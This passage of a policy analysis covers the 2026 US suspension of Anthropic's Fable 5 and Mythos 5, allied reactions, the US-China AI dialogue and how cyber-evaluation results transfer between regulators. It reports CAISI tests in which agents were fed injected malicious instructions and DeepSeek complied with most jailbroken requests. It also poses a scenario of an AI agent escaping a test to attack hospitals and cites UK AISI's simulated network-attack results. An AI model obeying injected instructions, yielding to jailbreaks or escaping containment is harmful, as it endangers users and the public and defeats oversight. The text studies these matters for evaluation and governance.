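Lutnick's order named only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available. Even the NSA reportedly lost access to Mythos, according to Financial Express' *US lifts curbs on Anthropic’s powerful AI models*. Many Europeans nevertheless thought the suspension affected only foreigners. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) describes it as a suspension for non-US users.

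Accounts also differ on whether the suspension lasted 18 or 19 days. Commerce imposed the controls on 12 June and lifted them on 30 June, 18 days later. Anthropic restored access on 1 July, so most customers were without the models for 19 days.

Some American organisations got Mythos 5 back sooner. In a letter of 26 June, Lutnick removed the licence requirement for a list of organisations and their foreign employees. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes him as reserving the right to change the list "at any time". The list reportedly included more than 100 organisations, all of them American according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). By then the government was distinguishing mainly by the organisation's nationality. A German engineer could use Mythos 5 at a listed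 American electricity company, for example, but not at a German one.

The controls ended after Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company also promised the US government earlier access to its models and safeguards, and dedicated staff and computing power for joint research.

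Lutnick wrote publicly that officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", although Executive Order 14409 does not authorise mandatory approval. In July, Kessler told Congress more directly that companies now knew his bureau could limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the order's voluntary process.

### What allied governments and customers said

The European Commission agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but objected to the US export controls. Its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, called the concerns a shared challenge and said that emergency measures should not discriminate against partners (Bertuzzi, 2026, *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The Commission's digital chief, Henna Virkkunen, said Europe was an economic opportunity and not a security risk (Newman, 2026, *EU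 calls for cooperation on frontier AI after US blocks Anthropic models*).

Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, blamed dependence on big AI models. He said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that countries would be doing something wrong if they did not diversify (Bloomberg, *Carney Says Anthropic Ban Shows Risk of Relying on Big AI Models*, 2026).

French politicians were much harsher. Prime Minister Sébastien Lecornu said that France could not rely on the goodwill of partners who could cut off access, and announced that the civil service would use a tool from the French developer Mistral. In *Trump's Anthropic crackdown sets off AI alarms for US allies*, Bergen and Nussbaum also quote Alexandra Geese, a German member of the European Parliament, who said the ban showed that the US government saw Europe as an enemy.

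The British government tried to negotiate an exemption. City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban* cites a Telegraph report in which an unnamed source said Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. American officials indicated they were more likely to lift the controls for everyone, and two weeks later they did. Britain's close intelligence partnership with the United States does not seem to have brought it earlier relief.

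At the G7 summit in Evian, French President Emmanuel Macron led talks on supplying the most advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The arrangement would have given selected allies access without challenging the US government's right to decide who received it. Chatham House warned that such a scheme would increase other countries' fears of being left behind.

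Anthropic's customers mostly wanted the models back. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions. They objected because defenders use these models to find flaws in their own software. Customers abroad also had alternatives. The German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity* notes that the best Chinese models reportedly do most of what Fable 5 does, and that American export controls cannot restrict them.

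### European and British testers' access to Mythos

Foreign officials were already unhappy about their access to Mythos before the Commerce Department's June order. Anthropic at first limited Project Glasswing to American participants, and foreign diplomats complained about the restriction, according to a Brookings commentary. In early June, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the European Union access. The order ended that offer within days.

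Accounts of what the EU lost are inconsistent. TNW's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, among the organisations the order cut off, but also describes ENISA's access as still under discussion a few days earlier. ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, so in June it had most likely been offered access but did not yet have it. By late June the Commission was negotiating with the White House over a product it had previously discussed with Anthropic.

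When ENISA finally received Mythos 5, Anthropic had already released a newer version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September, which ENISA did not have. UK AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 before its launch either. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says, citing the Financial Times, that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before release, and that comparable American organisations did receive it. British officials feared that American AI companies were becoming protectionist to align with the Trump administration.

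Anthropic gave no public explanation, and no evidence has emerged that the US government asked it to withhold the model. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-6 Astra before its public release that same month, which is evidence against a general policy of excluding the British. But the episode shows that UK AISI is in a weak position, because its access depends on developers' consent and a company can end it without any export order.

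### Does lost access lead to distrust of American findings?

Critics of security framing can argue from these events that foreign regulators will discount what American testers tell them, because American controls treat people differently by nationality, the criteria for the controls are secret, and the people who test the models work with intelligence agencies. The three premises are well supported, but the conclusion is an inference.

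Lutnick's letter proves that the US controls discriminated by nationality. However, the discrimination was legally in force for only 18 days, and for most of that time Americans had no access to the models either.

The secrecy is also well documented. The government did not release the 12 June letter, which Bloomberg obtained and published four days later. When members of Congress wrote to Commerce on 18 June, they had to rely on "publicly available accounts", as their letter acknowledges (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). The threshold in Executive Order 14409 is also classified. Opposition legislators and foreign regulators were thus in much the same position, which suggests that the secrecy was not aimed at foreigners in particular.

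There is evidence linking CAISI to intelligence agencies, but these links do not show that it has altered or withheld a test result. The NSA's director decides which models the executive order covers, and CAISI can test models in classified settings. Chatham House also cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the NSA use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. A European official could reasonably wonder whether an agency that uses a model to attack computer systems would disclose everything the model can do.

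The conclusion has the least support. Regnier, Carney, Lecornu and Geese complained about losing access or about dependence, but none of them disputed an American test result. Regnier agreed that the models posed a serious cybersecurity problem, which was the basis of the American case. A person can consider a government an unreliable supplier and still trust its laboratory's measurements.

The argument is more convincing when it is about allies' ability to check American test results. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence governments would rely on in a crisis. UK AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, yet the order, as written, covered it like any other foreign body. An institute that cannot use a model cannot repeat an American test on it. Even if its government does not suspect the Americans of dishonesty, it must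 take their result on trust or do without it.

### Evidence that governments still cooperate

Britain is the clearest evidence that security language does not by itself destroy trust. The British government put "Security" in its AI institute's name in 2025, and other governments still sought the institute's findings on Mythos. Those findings were specific enough that a foreign official could learn from them without access to the model. In April, UK AISI reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete its simulated 32-step attack on a network, succeeding in three of ten attempts.

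The comparison is imperfect because Britain had fewer reasons for a conflict of interest. It was testing another country's product and had not cut anyone off from it. But if the word "security" were the main problem, the British institute should have lost trust too. Publication and control over access seem to matter more than the label.

The United Arab Emirates and other countries still signed the US-backed San Francisco Declaration in November 2026, five months after the suspension, so the June order had evidently not made cooperation with Washington unacceptable to them. Their signatures are weaker evidence that they trust American tests, because a government may sign to stay close to the supplier of the best models. The Emirates have a particular interest in doing so, since Chatham House lists them among the places where the US government and American developers are investing in data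 centres.

Other governments have supported the Paris call for AI safety and security, issued the same month, without the two leading AI powers, the United States and China. These governments can regulate American models on their own territory whether or not the United States joins them. But they need developers' cooperation to examine a model before its release, and in June they also needed the US government's permission.

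A country could want American models and also want safety commitments that do not depend on the US government, so the declaration and the call do not neatly separate governments that trust the United States from those that do not.

### Other reasons for distrust

Much of the distrust predates the suspension. Fortune (2026) cites unexpected tariffs and Trump's demand that Denmark surrender Greenland. It also reports that the European Parliament had replaced Google with the French search engine Qwant, and that Germany, France and the Netherlands had moved public-sector infrastructure off Microsoft. Bergen and Nussbaum add the Iran war and doubts about Trump's commitment to NATO. European officials would have had reasons to seek alternatives even if Commerce had never written to Anthropic.

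The dates support this explanation. The EU launched its "tech sovereignty" initiative in early June, before the order, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Earlier in the year, Carney had called for a coalition of "middle powers" in which Canada, Britain and European countries would share computing resources with Japan and South Korea. Liz Kendall, the UK Technology Secretary, also has her own "middle powers" initiative. Brookings counts some 46 countries putting public money into about 135 national AI projects, far too many to be explained by the events of a few weeks in June.

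Some of the strongest reactions also came from people with something to gain, so their language is a poor measure of how much trust had fallen, even if their concerns were sincere. Mistral was seeking investment at a valuation of €20 billion, and the Canadian developer Cohere reported a "huge" amount of interest after the ban. The chief executive of the French company Dataiku called it a "fantastic moment" for Europe. Two of the French politicians who condemned the order were competing for the presidency.

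The administration's long quarrel with Anthropic is another possible cause. The Pentagon applied its supply-chain label after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Foreign officials who saw the June order as part of that quarrel might distrust this administration's motives without objecting to security controls in general. The restricted release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 in the same month weakens this explanation, because OpenAI had no comparable conflict with the government.

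Unlike tariffs and Greenland, the suspension made the threat of an American "kill switch" for technology concrete. Europeans had long discussed the possibility, but Bergen and Nussbaum describe those conversations as theoretical until 12 June. Mathilde Velliet of the French Institute for Foreign Relations told them that the order had turned a familiar worry into a real event. Lecornu cited the cutoff when he announced the move to Mistral, but a government is unlikely to have chosen a supplier for its civil service in four days, so the order probably strengthened the case for existing plans.

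Dependence on American suppliers best explains how the controls affected allied governments' trust. It accounts for Carney's view that nobody had done anything wrong, and for British officials' alarm in September, when Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 without any known order from Washington. If dependence is the main cause, publishing better test reports would help foreign regulators judge American models but would do little for governments that fear losing access to them. Those governments would want a guarantee of access, which Lutnick's letter of 26 June did not give.

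## How China and the United States read each other's security claims, and what they still agreed

In June 2026, allied governments complained about losing access to American models, which China did not officially have. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that American developers do not officially serve users in China and that the Chinese government has not approved any American model. Chinese researchers and companies still use the models through proxies abroad, which the authorities had tolerated.

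The two governments therefore mostly distrust each other's motives. When an American official or company calls a model dangerous, a Chinese official has to decide whether the danger is real or the warning is part of a plan to hold China back.

### How a safety warning can look like containment

The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, a mid-2026 essay, explains how an honest warning can have this effect. It argues that Anthropic too often merges the claim that advanced AI needs strong safety governance with the claim that the United States and its leading laboratories should keep a decisive advantage over China. Someone could easily accept the first claim and reject the second.

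Evidence for the first claim also strengthens the second. If a model can help its user attack a power grid or design a pathogen, the US government has more reason to keep such models, and the chips that train them, out of China. Chinese officials then see the US government using American companies' warnings against China, and conclude that the companies are part of a national-security project. Both governments then face pressure to bring their own developers closer to the state, and each sees the other's doing this as a sign of militarisation.

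This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. Chinese officials can also point to real ties between American labs and the government. A former NSA director joined OpenAI's board, and according to reports in early June, the NSA was using Mythos to look for vulnerabilities in Chinese networks. If those reports are right, a Chinese official has good reason to regard Mythos as a weapon, whatever Anthropic's reasons for warning about it.

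Anthropic refused the Pentagon, which a state laboratory would hardly have done, so the refusal is evidence of the company's independence. But according to the essay, Chinese analysts took the Pentagon's reaction as proof that Washington will not let a company's values override US security demands.

American analysts make a similar mistake when they treat Chinese laboratories as effectively nationalised. The Chinese government steers its developers through procurement, access to computing power and rules on registering models. But the developers still depend on talented engineers, commercial customers and open research, all of which they could lose in a state takeover. The essay adds that there is no evidence that Chinese laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military industry. This is only weak reassurance, because outsiders can learn much less about military contracts in China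 than in the United States.

The essay attributes part of the problem to comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons, and praises Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia for rejecting them. Huang has a commercial interest in doing so, because such comparisons would help to keep his company's chips out of China. But the argument doesn't depend on him. If Beijing already assumes that the laboratories and the government work together, it will take a chief executive's comparison as a statement of American intentions.

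Chinese officials distrust American motives, but they have not dismissed the American warnings about hacking. MacCarthy reports that China's leaders fear the United States will use advanced models to attack their networks, and that China is moving to keep its own most capable models closed and limit them to approved users. The Chinese government may also like closed models because they are easier to control politically. Still, if officials thought the hacking danger was only an American pretext, they would have less reason to restrict models that have won Chinese developers customers around the world.

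### Warnings about each other's models

CAISI's evaluations of Chinese models are the most technical part of this dispute. In September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American models from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks. The best American model outscored the best DeepSeek model on almost all of them.

CAISI also tested how easily an attacker could misuse the models. It tested agents, which are programs that use a model to carry out tasks for a person, by placing malicious instructions in the material they were working with. Agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents running on the American models. When the testers used a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models.

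These results are useful to a bank deciding whether to build a service for its customers on DeepSeek. They are less informative about determined criminals, who can strip out an open model's safeguards. Because the model is open, a Chinese or European laboratory can repeat CAISI's tests, which makes the findings easier to trust than a warning based on secret evidence.

Other parts of the evaluation make it easy for Chinese readers to see it as a contest between the two countries. CAISI counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that it considered inaccurate or misleading, and found four times as many in DeepSeek's answers as in the American models'. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the report as proof that American AI dominates and that relying on foreign AI is dangerous, so a Chinese official could accept all its numbers and still see it as advertising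 for American AI.

MacCarthy writes that the State Department also instructed embassies around the world to publicise the dangers of Chinese models. The Defense Department and other agencies already ban those models from government systems, and two House committees are investigating their security risks.

He reports that Chinese authorities recently told users to uninstall and avoid Anthropic's models, citing security flaws that allow the US government to monitor users. He does not describe the flaws. Outsiders would also find this claim harder to check than CAISI's claims about DeepSeek, because Anthropic does not publish its models' weights.

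Both governments have commercial reasons for such warnings. MacCarthy cites an analyst's estimate that Chinese open models account for more than a third of enterprise use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. Airbnb reportedly uses a model from the Chinese company Alibaba in customer service. A ban would therefore protect American developers from Chinese competitors whose models American companies have chosen to use. China can point to this commercial motive to explain the security findings, although the motive doesn't make them false.

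### Does "safety" mean the same thing in Washington, Brussels and Beijing?

Two governments could also misunderstand each other because they use the same word for different things. Guo and Zhang (January 2026) tested this idea in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* by studying which words occur near each other in official policy documents. The documents date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and China's Global AI Governance Initiative.

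They cleaned the texts, joined phrases such as "high risk" into single terms, and moved a window 15 terms wide through each text. Terms that appeared in the same window counted as occurring together. To separate meaningful pairs from words that are simply common, they used a score called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))] / −ln p(x, y)

p(x) is the share of windows containing the term x, and p(x, y) is the share containing both terms. The score is 0 if two terms occur together as often as expected by chance, and 1 if they only occur together.

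Guo and Zhang then drew a network for each jurisdiction, with terms as points and strong associations as links. The most connected terms show what the documents are mainly about. A second measure, eigenvector centrality, gives a term a high score if it is linked to other well-connected terms. They use it to find the procedures or sectors through which each government exercises power.

| | EU | United States | China |
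| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Most connected term | High risk | Risk | *Anquan* (safety and security) |
| Highest eigenvector centrality | Conformity assessment | Education | Generated content |
| Closest term to "safety" | Health (0.52) | Robustness (0.38) | Stability (0.24) |
| What is governed, in Guo and Zhang's interpretation | A product to certify | A system to make reliable | Infrastructure to keep socially stable |

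They conclude that the three governments regulate different things under the same name, which they call structural incommensurability. They argue that technical adjustment alone therefore cannot achieve coordination.

The evidence for the American result is very thin. The counts show "robustness" in only 15 windows, 14 of which also contain "safety". Each window is 15 terms wide and moves forward one term at a time, so a word that occurs once falls into exactly 15 windows. The processed American texts therefore most likely contain "robustness" only once. The same is true of "reliability", the second-closest term. The European association with "health" is much more solid, because "health" appears in 975 windows and so must occur at least 65 times. In the Chinese texts, "stability" appears in 135 windows, so it must occur at least nine times.

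The Chinese result is also partly due to the language, because *anquan* means both safety and security. Any count of the word combines the two, even if the officials who wrote the documents distinguish between them.

The American texts are also a poor guide to policy in 2026. Biden's order is no longer in force, and the study's prominent American terms, such as education, employment and privacy, have little to do with the hacking and weapons risks behind Executive Order 14409. Word associations show only what documents discuss together, not what inspectors check, which companies a government punishes or whether two officials would agree about a particular test. Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal that practice may not follow.

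CAISI's DeepSeek report suggests a narrower version of their conclusion. Both governments could consider it a failure if a model helps a criminal after a simple jailbreak. But CAISI's test counts an answer that repeats the Communist Party's position as a defect, while a Chinese content regulator may want that answer. The two governments are therefore more likely to agree on tests of hacking or weapons assistance than on a general judgement that a model is safe.

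### The September agreement in two versions

The two governments still agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI, which the Chinese government confirmed after Trump and Xi discussed the subject in Beijing in mid-May. Both countries were worried about terrorists and criminal gangs misusing the technology, according to the South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Fudan University's AI governance institute said in a commentary that the summit had helped to put AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks (Fudan University, 2026).

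Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, compared the two governments' statements on the May summit and found that the United States promoted deals while China promoted a doctrine. Both claimed to have agreed on stability but meant different things by it, which she called a "mutually useful ambiguity".

The AI dialogue began only in September. On the 20th, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an AI incident alert system to Chinese officials in New York, and the two sides kept American controls on chip exports out of the discussion, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026). Xi arrived in the United States three days later. By the end of his visit, both governments had announced the dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

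The White House published its version on the night of 25 September. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, with another meeting by November, and a bilateral communication channel for incidents. The White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence".

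China's Ministry of Commerce followed with the Chinese version on 28 September, in *商务部美大司负责人解读第八轮中美经贸磋商成果*, its explanation of the latest trade talks. It announces the same dialogue and channel, but uses the ordinary Chinese term for artificial intelligence throughout. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also uses "AI" in its English report, *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The Chinese government did not adopt the name in this text, whatever the leaders said about it in private.

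The ministry's text adds that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue within the two countries' existing trade consultations. They held the first session during the talks of 20 to 23 September and agreed to hold another before the end of November. AI is the seventh of ten items in the text, after financial services and before an extension of the tariff truce. The Chinese news outlet Caixin gave AI more prominence. Its headline, *中美达成八点成果共识 同意建立人工智能事件的沟通渠道* (2026), mentions only one of the summit's eight agreed points, the AI incident channel.

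Before the talks, the Cairo Review essay warned that they would help only if both sides sent people who understood AI, hacking and intelligence. It mentioned rumours that Cai Qi, whom it calls Xi's security czar, would take part. He Lifeng and Bessent, who lead the talks, are economic officials, so the dialogue depends on the specialists they bring with them.

Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese text does not specify this either. The leaders also seemed to want different things from the talks. Trump wrote beforehand that he wanted to leave super intelligence "exactly where it is" and that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). Xi said at the White House that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under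 human control.

### What happened in November

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations that he expected the two governments to use the dialogue next to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. He also said they should "harbor no illusions" about their differences.

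An exchange of testing practices would be more useful to international governance than an emergency channel. Officials might use the channel once a year or never, but knowing how the other side tests models would help them judge each finding it published. Exchanging testing practices would also require less trust than exchanging results, because a government can describe how it measures hacking ability without revealing what a particular model can do.

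Five days after the speech, the State Department announced the San Francisco Declaration, which the United States had signed with nine partners including Britain, Japan and India. It mainly aims to protect the supply chains behind AI, and commits the signatories to cooperate against theft and smuggling of AI technology. When a reporter asked about it the next day, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that AI should benefit all humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groupings. Her reply, quoted in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026), fits the Cairo Review's argument well, because the Chinese government objected to being left out of what the State Department described as protection from theft and coercion.

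Mao added that the two governments were still in contact about the leaders' meeting, so the declaration did not stop the talks. But the incident channel was not yet working in mid-November, almost two months after it was announced. VOA, citing Reuters, said the two sides had so far relied largely on direct contact between senior officials.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent then told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports Bessent's account and also quotes Xinhua, China's state news agency, which reported Xi as saying that the countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The Xinhua text that Rediff quotes does not mention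 military decisions.

The military understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, according to VOA, so the main evidence for it is Bessent's summary, which is vague on the points that matter most. A human is "involved" in a decision whether an officer approves each strike or only switches on a system in the morning and lets it choose its own targets. Bessent also did not explain which military actions count as major.

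An earlier agreement shows that the two governments can put such a commitment in writing. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House published this in its account of their meeting. The Shenzhen understanding is much less well documented, possibly in part because it covers far more decisions. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents, and a strict rule requiring human approval would slow those decisions.

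It is unclear whether the second session of the Bessent–He dialogue took place by its November deadline. Bessent had said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and the leaders discussed AI there. But VOA and Rediff's coverage of Shenzhen mentions neither a separate session nor an exchange of testing methods. The two governments may have counted the leaders' meeting as the session, held one privately or missed the deadline. The only reported AI result from Shenzhen is the unwritten understanding on military decisions.

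### Shared danger or summit diplomacy?

One explanation for these steps is that both governments came to fear the same things. The Cairo Review essay says the dialogue was on the agenda in May primarily because of Mythos, which Anthropic had announced the month before. Criminals with a powerful hacking model could attack banks in either country. An alert system suits this danger because a government that sees an AI-driven attack coming from the other's territory needs to find out quickly whether the other government ordered it.

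Another explanation is that two leaders who met often needed agreements to announce. Bessent said that the relationship between Trump and Xi now defines relations between their countries, and he called the frequency of their meetings historic (Newsroom America, *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China*, 2026). The timing supports this explanation. The first session of the AI dialogue came four months after the May summit but only days before the next one, and the deadline for the second fell shortly after the meeting in Shenzhen. If fear of an attack had driven the schedule, the two governments would have had good reason to get the incident channel working between summits.

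Chinese state media and commentators offered a third explanation, that Washington wanted talks because it was losing the AI race. Asia Times (2026) reports that they pointed to the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. Those partnerships cannot explain why the talks began, because Trump and Xi had agreed to hold them two months earlier. But the claim shows that Chinese commentators could see even an American invitation to discuss safety as a competitive move.

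Talks about AI risk also predate Mythos. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva to discuss the subject in May 2024, under Biden. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) describes the 2026 dialogue as the first under Trump. Mythos probably helped to revive the idea of talks under an administration that disliked AI regulation.

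Shared danger most likely gave the two governments a subject to discuss, as supporters of security framing would predict, and the summits gave them an occasion to discuss it. They made progress by keeping that discussion separate from the AI race, which continued. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the United States would still restrict sales of advanced chips to China.

The arrangement is fragile because it depends on summits. The AI dialogue is part of the trade consultations, and the tariff truce negotiated there now runs only until 10 January 2027. A tariff dispute could interrupt the AI talks even if both governments remained as worried about the danger.

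### The information that neither government receives

In October, Lee and Hedlin identified a more basic problem with the incident channel. Developers in each country do not regularly give their own government the information it would need to report incidents.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a Chinese developer and starts attacking American hospitals. He Lifeng can warn Bessent only if the developer notices the escape and tells an official, who then has to recognize how serious it is and pass the report up. A delay at any of these points could mean that the American government first learns about the attack from the hospitals. It would then have to guess whether the Chinese government was responsible, which could lead to the kind of misunderstanding the channel is supposed to prevent.

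In the United States, the gap is mainly legal. No federal law specifically requires AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities, although some states have passed reporting laws. The president's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, is working on ways for companies to report security breaches and other incidents, but it is not a regulator, so another body would have to make its recommendations binding. Until then, the American end of the channel depends on companies voluntarily reporting problems with their own products.

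The Chinese government has much more power to demand information, but Lee and Hedlin doubt that its officials can always use what they receive, because some agencies lack the technical skill to assess a frontier model. Officials have visited Chinese laboratories to discuss restricting the release of the most advanced models, which suggests that the government is trying to learn more. Lee and Hedlin want the government to require developers to have internal safety-testing teams, enough computing power for the tests, and test results before they release a model.

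Open models would be difficult for both governments even with perfect reporting rules. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can no longer see most of what people do with the model, so it may not know of any incident to report. Lee and Hedlin point to a framework by the Chinese developer Z.ai and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety organisation, that addresses this problem before release. Developers would publish "green" models in full. They would release "yellow" models in stages, give them only to approved researchers, or keep them on their own servers while they study the risks of publishing the weights. They would hold back "red" models until a review was complete.

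## How test results can be made usable by a regulator in another country

When one government warns another about a dangerous model, the second has to work out what the warning means. "The model completed a network attack" could describe a model that broke into a well-defended bank or one that took over an undefended practice network. A regulator in Brussels or Ottawa can tell the difference only if the testers recorded how they ran the test.

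UK AISI's 2026 tests of Claude Mythos Preview are a useful example because the institute ran the same test on two versions of the model. The test, "The Last Ones", is a simulated 32-step network attack that UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* says would take a human about 20 hours. The first version took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI's later post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, reports 6 of 10 for a newer version.

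### One test from start to finish

A second regulator first needs to know exactly which model the testers used. The name "Mythos Preview" is not enough, because both sets of attempts involved a model with that name, and UK AISI tested two checkpoints, or saved versions. The regulator also needs to know which company ran the model for the testers. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the international network of government testing institutes, warns that two providers can serve the same underlying model with materially different capabilities. For example, one might compress the model to save computing power or let it read less text at once.

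Every report should also state whether the testers had black-box, grey-box or white-box access, as *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) recommends. With black-box access, testers can only send requests and read the answers. White-box access lets them examine the model's inner workings, and grey-box access falls between the two. A regulator worried about theft of the model's weights would learn little from a black-box test, because a thief could alter the model in ways that those testers could not try.

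Safeguards can also change the result. If a model refuses to attack a network, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may have lacked the ability anyway. NAAIMES asks testers to record whether the safeguards were on, explain that choice and describe any jailbreaks they tried. UK AISI's post about the first Mythos checkpoint does not mention safeguards. The three successes show that no safeguard reliably prevented the attack, but a foreign reader cannot tell whether safeguards caused any of the seven failures.

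The regulator then needs to know what help the model had. UK AISI told Mythos Preview to attack and gave it access to the network. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. The model's performance was still improving near that limit, so UK AISI expects that a higher limit would have produced better results.

Testing a model with a smaller token budget can greatly understate its abilities. In a separate set of shorter hacking tasks, UK AISI allowed only 2.5 million tokens per task so it could compare new models with old ones. It also used a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work through a task in steps. Under these limits, the institute could estimate the length of task each model would complete 80 percent of the time. When it removed the token limit, the models succeeded so often that it could no longer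 make this estimate. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt under the limit, and the sixth on every attempt without it.

The scoring rule can change a comparison just as much. Claude Opus 4.6 also had ten attempts at The Last Ones and never took over the network. If testers count only complete takeovers, Mythos Preview scores 30 percent and Opus 4.6 scores zero. If they count the average share of steps completed, the scores are 69 and 50 percent. Mythos appears to have an ability that Opus lacks under the first rule, but only a moderate advantage under the second. A regulator deciding whether a model can carry out an attack alone would care about takeovers, but the average share of steps is more useful for tracking gradual progress.

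Testers can also count a task as solved if any one of several attempts succeeds, a rule called pass@k, where k is the number of attempts. If each attempt at The Last Ones had an independent 30 percent chance of success, five attempts would include at least one success 83 percent of the time. The pass@k figure is more relevant if an attacker can keep trying without being noticed.

### What three successes in ten can prove

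Ten attempts are very few. To see how much they leave open, a regulator can calculate a 95 percent confidence interval, a range of success rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. Wilson's formula, which copes well with small samples, gives the two ends of the range:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of attempts that succeeded, n is the number of attempts, and z is 1.96 for a 95 percent interval. The interval runs from about 11 to 60 percent for 3 successes in 10, and from about 31 to 83 percent for 6 in 10. The newer checkpoint could be far better at this attack, or both could have a true success rate of 45 percent.

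Two intervals can overlap even when there is a real difference, so it helps to compare the checkpoints directly. Together they succeeded in 9 of 20 attempts. If they were equally good, chance alone would split those nine successes at least as unevenly as six to three about 37 percent of the time. These attempts alone therefore do not establish that the newer version is better.

Running 40 attempts on each version would narrow the intervals to about 18–45 percent and 45–74 percent if the success rates stayed the same. But at 100 million tokens per attempt, testing each version could use up to four billion tokens, which a small institute may be unable to afford.

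UK AISI has other evidence that the newer checkpoint is better. The newer checkpoint completed a second simulated attack, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, and the earlier one never completed it. A foreign regulator who saw only the results for The Last Ones would have less reason to believe the newer checkpoint was better than one who saw both sets of results.

Even a narrow confidence interval estimates a model's performance only on tasks similar to those tested. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, by Canada's AI Safety Institute, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, for which the 95 percent interval for accuracy on similar questions is 74 to 89 percent. UK AISI's ten attempts all took place on one simulated network, so a regulator cannot use their interval to estimate how the model would do on a different network.

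The final report has to describe the limits of the test as well as the score. UK AISI explains, for example, that the network on which it tested Mythos Preview had no active defenders and that the model was not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. It concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once it has access to them, but does not claim the same for well-defended ones. ISED also wants testers to disclose their relationship with the developer. Government testers should also disclose their government's interests. NIST (2026), for example, writes that CAISI will "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the international network.

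### When several governments run the same tests

The network has tried to find out how well its members can test together, and published three joint exercises, in November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025. The American, British and Singaporean institutes published the first, a pilot. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that the pilot used two members' testing software, Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot.

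The second exercise covered cybersecurity and the safety of models in different languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) examines nine languages in detail, including Farsi, Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. It reports separately on whether the safeguards worked, how good the models' refusals were and how well the evaluators performed. The evaluators' performance matters a great deal to a foreign regulator, because a human or machine evaluator that misjudges answers in Telugu can make a model seem safer or more dangerous in that language than it is.

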